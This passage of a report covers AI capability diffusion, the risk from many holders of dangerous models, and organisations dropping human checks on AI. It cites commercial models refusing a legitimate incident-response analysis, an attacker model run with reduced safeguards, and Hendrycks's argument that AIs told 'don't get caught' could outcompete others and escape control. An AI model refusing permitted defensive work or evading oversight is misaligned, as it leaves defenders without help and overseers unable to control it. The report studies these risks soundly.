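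The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and δ is the monthly rate at which diffusion closes it. Once the follower catches up, the second term is zero because the follower has nothing left to learn from the leader. Gan's fitted δ is about 0.106 a month. If the leader stopped improving and the follower did no research of its own, diffusion would halve the gap about every 6.5 months (ln 2 divided by 0.106).

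In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, illustrates this. If the gap is 100 points, a follower that stays six months behind gains 100 points every six months, or 16.7 a month. In this example, 3.4 of those come from its own research and 13.3 from copying the leader. Six months after the leader stops, the follower is still 31 points behind and is gaining only 7.5 points a month, 4.1 of them from copying. Closing the remaining gap takes another six months.

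The formula for this catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example, u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months. Gan's full model gives the same 12 months with a lower δ of 0.106 because the follower's own research speeds up as it catches up.

In the full model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, and no frontier developer has stopped for long enough to show how fast its followers move without it. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgements and solved for the values that fit them. The share is sensitive to those judgements. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, it would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

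The equation also treats every channel as a steady flow. That may describe papers and staff moves fairly well, but if the leader released its weights or someone stole them, most of the gap could close in a day.

If the calibration is roughly right, secrecy and chip controls are about equally useful to a leader that wants to delay a follower's catching up. Using secrecy to cut diffusion by 10%, or chip controls to cut the follower's own research by 10%, adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Chip controls may cause a longer delay than this, because a follower short of chips also can't test or apply what it learns. The extra months matter most under an agreement to pause, when each side needs time to respond if the other cheats.

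### How far behind the followers are

Public measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the results also give a rough idea of the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), all published estimates in 2026. The latest are in Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026.

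| Open-weight model | Measured by | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 (released in June) | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Benchmark scores | 93 days |
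| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | Benchmark scores | 177 days |

To calculate the average lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test favors the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this index the lag had grown slightly.

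In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then shrank. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against company networks, which require a model to plan and act over many steps. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open models would match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry's later figure is consistent with the lag growing again after that jump, but the two sets of tests differ too much to be sure.

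The true lag is probably longer than most of these numbers. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models don't appear in the comparison.

The measured lags are also backward-looking, showing how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In Gan's scenario, the backward-looking gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is 12, so a measured lag of four months doesn't mean that a leader could be overtaken after pausing for four months.

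### Lag, gap and price

The lag in time, the gap in ability and the price can each change without the others, although people often treat a fall in one as a fall in all three. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. If task length doubled every two months instead, a lag of only three months would mean a wider gap, with closed models handling tasks 2.8 times as long.

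Leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap between them and other developers even if the gap in computing power stays the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes a widening gap plausible.

Kimi K3 lagged the leading models by only months, but the gap in capability was still large. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the leading US models completed 28.5. The test also included 41 recent flaws in the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models exploited about 20 of them well enough to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did not achieve this with any.

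Whether the gap is closing can depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between them eventually disappears because both approach that maximum. If the score has no maximum and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap disappears only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is computing power.

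Suppose the two developers' computing power C grows as aᵗ and bᵗ, with b larger than a. If capability is scored as log C, the gap between them is t(log b − log a), which keeps growing with time t. The gap would stay constant if the score were log log C, but few useful measures grow that slowly.

Whether a follower is catching up with the leader depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose the leader fails at 20% of tasks and the follower at 40%, and a few years later they fail at 1% and 2%. The gap in their success rates has shrunk from 20 percentage points to one, but the follower still fails twice as often. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One checks its work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so she will eventually notice little difference between the leader's model and the follower's. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible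 and will continue to prefer the leader's model.

If a harmful act requires only a fixed level of ability, followers will probably reach that level eventually, however far ahead the leader is by then. In a direct contest, such as one between AI-assisted hackers and AI-assisted defenders, the leader's advantage may remain valuable. The mathematics concerns the long run and does not provide a timeline for either case.

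*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from an online marketplace for AI models and finds that the price of using a model of given quality falls by about 70% a year. Prices fell because new models offered better value; sellers rarely changed the prices of existing ones. A lower price lets more people use a capability, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to build it, and the seller can still withdraw it, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. Prices could also fall without rivals getting closer to the leader, if the leader released all the cheaper models.

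## How the number of holders changes the risk

Because followers are often only months behind, a dangerous capability soon has several holders, and an open-weight release can give it thousands. Suppose each holder has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for instance by running a system that escapes control. If the holders are independent, the chance that none of n holders causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

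1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the yearly risk is 4.9% with five holders and 63% with a hundred. To bring the risk from a hundred holders down to 4.9%, p would have to fall to about 0.05%, a twentieth of its original value. This is the simplest form of the indirect route. The formula assumes that holders are independent, equally careful and unable to stop each other, but all three assumptions fail in practice.

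Holders that run copies of one model share its faults. If the whole 1% risk came from a hidden fault that shows up either everywhere or nowhere, a catastrophe would be no more likely with a hundred holders than with one, but it would hit all of them at once. If half of the 1% came from the shared fault and half from each holder's own conduct, the chance of a catastrophe with a hundred holders would be about 40%. Tse and colleagues expect correlated failures where many applications are built on a few open base models, and a fix helps only the users who choose to install it. Copies also diverge, because further training can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Each holder that adapts a model therefore adds some risk of its own.

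When some holders are less careful than others, one of them can account for most of the total risk. If ninety-nine holders each pose a 0.01% risk and one poses a 10% risk, the combined risk is 10.9%. Removing the reckless holder would lower it to about 1%, while removing any other would hardly change it.

Holders may also be able to stop each other. Suppose p is 1% and each of the other holders has an independent 5% chance of blocking a catastrophe once it begins. The yearly risk then rises from 1% with one holder to 7.3% with twenty, but falls to 0.6% with a hundred, because with that many holders at least one will almost certainly block it. This protection only works against harms that people can block. Defenders can cut off a hacked network, but a contagious virus is much harder to contain.

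### Weakest link and best shot

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute, but Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. The amount equals the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with city walls. If a city has one wall and its safety depends on the lowest point, the laziest builder determines how safe everyone is. If it has several walls and only the highest matters, everyone's safety depends on the hardest-working builder.

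Under the best-shot rule in Varian's model, the agent that gains most from reliability relative to the burden of effort does all the work, and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, effort beyond that of the least willing agent is wasted, so that agent sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable, and someone who finds it easy, which makes a best-shot system more reliable. If all the agents are identical, adding more doesn't change the reliability of either system.

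Preventing an AI catastrophe is close to a weakest-link problem if any holder could cause one, though in the arithmetic above extra care by one holder always helps a little. Finding a way to make AI systems safe is closer to a best-shot problem, since one developer's discovery can serve everyone if it is published. But every holder has to use it, which is a weakest-link problem again. Having more holders therefore makes it more likely that one of them finds a good method, but less likely that all of them adopt it.

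Laboratory experiments suggest how people behave under these rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least under weakest link, where nobody can rely on others to make up the difference, and greatest under best shot. In Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, groups tried to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was, and this uncertainty did the most damage under weakest link. AI developers face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how much care is enough.

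The rule also affects what the law should do. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, making agents pay for the failures they cause generally isn't enough to produce the right amount of effort. A court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it, which also gives everyone the same level to aim for.

### Why the most optimistic actor decides

A group can go wrong even if all its members are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but may misjudge its effects. If they decide separately, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them favours it. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for all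 of them, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose the true value of the step is −1, so nobody should take it, and each actor's estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor wrongly favours the step if its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, or 49.9% for four actors, 57.8% for five and 97% for twenty. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way, since the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value most. The highest estimate in a larger group tends to be further above the true value, even though the group's average estimate is usually more accurate.

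A decision to release a model's weights fits this description well. If four of five developers with similar models judge release too dangerous, the fifth can still go ahead, and nobody can undo it. The curse is weaker if the developers make the same mistakes. If they all relied on one safety test and shared its error, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 15.9% no matter how many developers there were. Commercial pressure makes the curse stronger, because a developer that would profit from a release has a motive to believe it is harmless.

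One actor can also block a step that needs everyone's agreement, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. A single developer could block a joint slowdown in AI this way if it thought the slowdown unnecessary.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share what they know, though they may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. They can also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one example, where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require about 1. Or they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, or to laws and institutions that prevent solo action. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proposed this last approach.

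The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied those around them have often done great good, as Harriet Tubman did by leading people out of slavery. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that conformity might not have improved on the historical record. But most of these people risked far less than the whole world, so their record is a poor guide to steps that could do irreversible damage everywhere.

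### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some holders will mean harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy for such people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, people would probably have destroyed many cities.

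Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

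| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's illustration | Why devastation becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easily made nuclear bombs | Destruction is so easy that the few people who want it are enough |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage |
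| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | The technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead |

The number of holders matters most for type 1, where the risk depends on how much destruction a capability allows as well as how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but civilisation probably would not if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. Limiting a capability to a few holders would do much less to reduce the other types of vulnerability. An AI race between only two developers can be type 2a if each gains by taking risks with everyone's future. The automated companies in *TASRA* resemble type 2b because each adds only a little to the general loss of control.

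Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, policing much more effectively and greatly strengthening global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. He says mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, and he also discusses its dangers. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, corrects the many readers who inferred from his doubts about the first two approaches that he was calling for mass surveillance. A government with that much surveillance power could take away people's control of their future by itself.

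Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously, and points out that vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. How dangerous a technology is therefore isn't entirely fixed before it is discovered, and a society can make some technologies less dangerous by preparing for them.

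### The case for wide access

Holders can also defend against attacks, find faults and keep each other in check, though this report has so far treated each new holder mainly as a source of danger.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an example of defence in its account of the response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. The attacker was mainly an OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, so in this case the restrictions hindered the defenders more than the attacker. One incident can't show how often this happens.

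Outsiders can also examine an open model more thoroughly. Tse and colleagues note that independent researchers can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and that some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights.

The risk of concentrated power may be the strongest argument for wide access. If one company or government held the most capable systems, it might be able to impose its will on everyone else, which would itself be a loss of control. Some firm opponents of wide access recognise this danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an eventual global halt to frontier AI. Under a single US national project, they rate the risk of misuse as low but the risk of a harmful and lasting political order, such as a global authoritarian regime, as high.

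Barnett and Scher expect open releases of highly capable models to drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors. They doubt that better defences would make up for this, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The argument that better defences would offset the risk is therefore stronger for software than for biology.

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai, which helped write their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can monitor what most holders do with a downloaded model.

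### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper models when releasing weights does more good than harm. It starts from the premise that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, while small organisations that need to defend themselves often have no such alternative.

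In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute. An immediate release would therefore add more to defenders' expected capability at that point, provided the released AI is equally useful to both groups. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability as to defenders'.

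Opportunistic attackers get almost the full benefit of a release because they lack the means to find a substitute. Commey weighs this harm, and the drawback that released weights can't be recalled, against the benefits of wider use. He compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
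| Selected defenders first, then public release | High misuse, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

In this model, safeguards are worth having because they deter casual misusers, even though experts can remove them. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Nobody has measured how long real adversaries or defenders take to find a substitute, so developers can't yet use the model to decide what to do.

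Developers' own interests are also a poor guide to whether a model should be released. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from withholding it, whether or not this makes anyone safer, and a company that releases a model may gain by undercutting a competitor even if misuse of the model harms the public.

### Using the lag to build defences

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from malicious people indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so few developers can reach it and governments can watch them. But any fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so controls on it would have to cover more and more people,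 becoming more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls have been enormously costly, even though governments can police a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

Toner proposes treating the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, power grid operators could overhaul their security, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. Limited delays to open releases and earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities would both lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adaptation to complement limits on AI capabilities.

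Commey's model gives a rough idea of how long the buffer needs to be. If selected defenders put their protection in place at a rate μ, and everyone else gets the model after τ years, the chance that a defender is ready before both the adversary and the public have it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversary's rate. With λ at 0.95, a six-month buffer, close to many of the measured lags, gives a 60% chance if defenders need about five months on average. If they need two years, the chance is 18%, and extending the buffer to a year raises it only to 26%. Software companies can often issue a fix within months, but new vaccines and better-protected power grids may take years.

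Toner accepts that AI could advance too fast for this strategy to prevent catastrophe. She also says her argument does not cover loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### What novices gained in a laboratory

The harm from wide access depends on how much a model adds to what people can already find online. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google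 DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the other procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

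So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so these results don't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are also more than a year old now, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

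A small increase in each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe can matter when there are many holders. If a million people each had a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk would be 9.5%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, the total would rise to 13%, and a multiplier at the top of the plausible range would raise it to 23%. The trial can't show whether an effect on single laboratory tasks would carry over to a whole attack, and nobody knows the true starting risk.

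### When another holder makes the world safer

When the total risk is small, it is roughly n × p, the number of holders times the risk from each. A new holder that is as dangerous as the existing ones therefore lowers the total only if it cuts the risk from every holder, including itself, by more than 1/(n + 1). It might do this by blocking attacks, finding faults or publishing safety methods. The cut must exceed about 17% if there are already five holders, but only about 1% if there are a hundred.

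More holders are therefore likelier to reduce the risk in these conditions:

- The newcomers are more careful than the existing holders.
- People can detect the harm early and stop or repair it.
- Defenders can put a capability to use faster than attackers can.
- Attackers could soon get an equivalent elsewhere, while defenders could not.

Adding holders is more likely to raise the risk if a single mistake is irreversible, if some of the new holders want to do harm, or if any holder can take a step alone that binds everyone. An advanced biological capability could meet all three conditions, while a tool for finding software flaws may meet few of them.

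This arithmetic covers only the catastrophes that holders cause, not the danger that one of them uses its systems to rule the others. The calculated risk is lowest with a single holder, but that holder has no rival that could resist it. Going from one holder to several can therefore make an accident more likely and domination less likely.

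## Why users and organisations hand decisions to AI

An organisation can use AI every day without letting it decide anything. A bank might ask a model to summarise loan applications while its staff approve or reject each one. The model might then recommend decisions for an employee to confirm. Later it might decide by itself while someone reviews a sample of its decisions, and eventually nobody may review any. The bank uses AI throughout, but it delegates more at each step.

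### The choice facing one organisation

Suppose an insurer pays an employee $20 to settle a claim. An AI system costs $1 a claim, or $9 if an employee checks its answer. The system gets 2% of claims wrong, and each uncaught mistake costs the insurer $150. An unchecked decision therefore costs $4 on average, $1 for the system and $3 for mistakes. Even if checking catches every mistake, the insurer saves $5 a claim by not checking.

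Each mistake may also hurt the customer. If that harm comes to $400, the average combined cost to the insurer and customer is $12 without the check and $9 with it, so checking would be worth the money. But the insurer has little reason to check unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the customer's loss. Competition also discourages checking, because an insurer that checks every claim has higher costs than one that doesn't.

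Suppose the system improves and gets only 0.2% of claims wrong. An unchecked decision then costs just $2.10, even counting the customer's losses, so checking is a waste of money. This example shows both routes to a loss of control. While the system is unreliable, skipping the check lets technical failures through, which is the indirect route. Once the system is reliable, every insurer has a good reason to hand over the decision, and people may come to depend on systems that do exactly what their owners want.

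A ministry has no ordinary competitors, but a limited budget and a queue of people waiting for permits can still push it to hand decisions to AI. Armies mainly face pressure to act quickly. If enemy systems choose targets within seconds, a commander who takes a minute to confirm each shot may lose the weapons before firing them. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge of firing, but neither can easily do so unless the other does too.

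Organisations usually drop their checks on AI gradually. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a company whose AI has spent a year producing advertisements from detailed human instructions. The company realises that it can instead ask for a new campaign based on past successes. For open-ended jobs like this, it may give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The human overseers find nothing to correct, so the company removes them to save money. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a system that makes one disastrous decision every ten years, on average, has about a 90% chance of getting through any single year without one.

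### Spread without a change of mind

Delegation can also spread without any firm changing its policy, because the firms that delegate outgrow the rest. If firms that delegate start with 10% of an industry's output and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%, the delegating firms' share rises to about 30% after ten years and 62% after twenty.

The result depends heavily on how large the advantage is and whether it lasts. The table below adds two variations, in which the other firms still grow by 5% a year.

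| Firms that delegate | Share at start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 20% a year | 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Grow 20% a year, but one in twenty fails each year | 10% | 20% | 37% | 57% |
| Grow 7% a year | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

A yearly failure rate of 12.5% would cancel the advantage, since 1.2 × 0.875 is 1.05. Selection therefore works against reckless firms only when they suffer the harm themselves. If the harm falls on customers or the public, the figures in the first row don't change. Real competitors would also copy a successful firm, which would spread delegation faster and then end the difference in growth.

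### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Variation. Individuals differ, as AI agents do in their goals and planning ability.
2. Retention. Later versions resemble earlier ones, as they do when developers adapt an existing model or reuse its training data.
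3. Differential fitness. Some variants spread more than others, as when customers prefer one agent and competitors imitate it.

None of these conditions involves DNA, and Hendrycks thinks web browsers meet them too. Internet Explorer died out after losing to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The AI with the looser rule has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. Some developers could build well-behaved systems and still lose the market to those who didn't. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably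 be selfish and that people could lose control of their future to them.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the case for natural selection favoring AIs was a verbal argument for an extreme conclusion. He asked for a formal model of the kind common in both evolutionary biology and economics.

Boudry and Friederich make a more detailed objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. Blind selection favours selfishness because selfish animals leave more offspring, but when people decide which animals reproduce, the outcome depends on what those people want. They think Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers both processes, then draws a conclusion that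 follows only for blind selection.

They add that AI developers borrow from each other's work and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes within separate lines of descent. They also argue that competition doesn't have to reward danger. Aviation, for example, became safer in a competitive market. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed its systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger.

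*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare experiment on the question. Each simulated market contained 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and received 100 units of currency. When an agent ran out of money, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

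One kind of market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged them for each token they wrote and did not fine them for wrong answers.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 and 160 |
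| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 and 383 |

Selection for brevity in the market that charged for tokens made the model worse at arithmetic, because it does better when it writes out its working. That market never rewarded inaccuracy itself. Its surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or their results, so they couldn't have been scheming. The changes in the market without selection were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording alone may improve accuracy.

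This experiment gives some support to both sides. The market with fines for wrong answers produced accurate agents, much as a breeder selecting for accuracy would. The market without fines paid for any answer, which real buyers would soon stop doing if the mistakes were easy to see. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and a very simple task, and none of their agents became power-hungry. The experiment supports the worry that selection can ruin a quality nobody is checking, which is more modest than Hendrycks's worry.

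In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought the ecosystem scenarios were further off than the three researchers had suggested. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The principle gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't show how close the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh proposed measuring whether a given deployment can evolve enough to need controls, which would make part of the dispute testable.

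A company that lets AI agents choose, configure and copy other agents makes those agents the breeders. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection still wouldn't be blind, because intelligent AI systems would direct their successors' development deliberately. This is only limited reassurance, because people would no longer be making the choices.

### What people can afford to check

Darwin observed, in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, that human breeders can select only for "external and visible characters". Customers and managers can likewise choose AI systems only by what they can see of them, and Hendrycks warns that a system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful.

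*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that the AI did it properly. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on people's time and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show. As a result, the gap widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. The paper calls this the measurability gap.

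| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The theory suggests that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on early because a person can judge their output in seconds. Longer and more important tasks are harder to judge, but the pressure to use AI for them remains. In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm gains by using unverified AI and leaves much of the risk to everyone else, like the insurer that skips its $8 check.

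Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer seniors. Meanwhile, existing experts turn what they know into training data for the AI systems that replace them. Firms can use a second AI system to check the first, but the two may share blind spots. In the insurer's case, a second system that missed one mistake in ten would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2%. If shared blind spots made it miss half the mistakes, the rate would fall only to 1%.

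This theory's weak point is its assumption that checking AI's work must always take a lot of effort. Computers can run tests on software and check formal proofs with little effort, so people can delegate a lot in those areas without taking much on trust. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI is improving fastest where people can check it. The trouble would come from open-ended work that looks good enough to use, such as a business strategy whose flaws take years to appear.

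### How fast adoption spreads

Marketing researchers have a standard model of how quickly a new product catches on. In the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, the rate of adoption is

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- M is the number of people or firms that will ever adopt the product.
- N is the number that have adopted it so far, so M − N is the number still to come.
- p is the rate at which those still to come adopt it independently of other adopters, for instance because of advertising.
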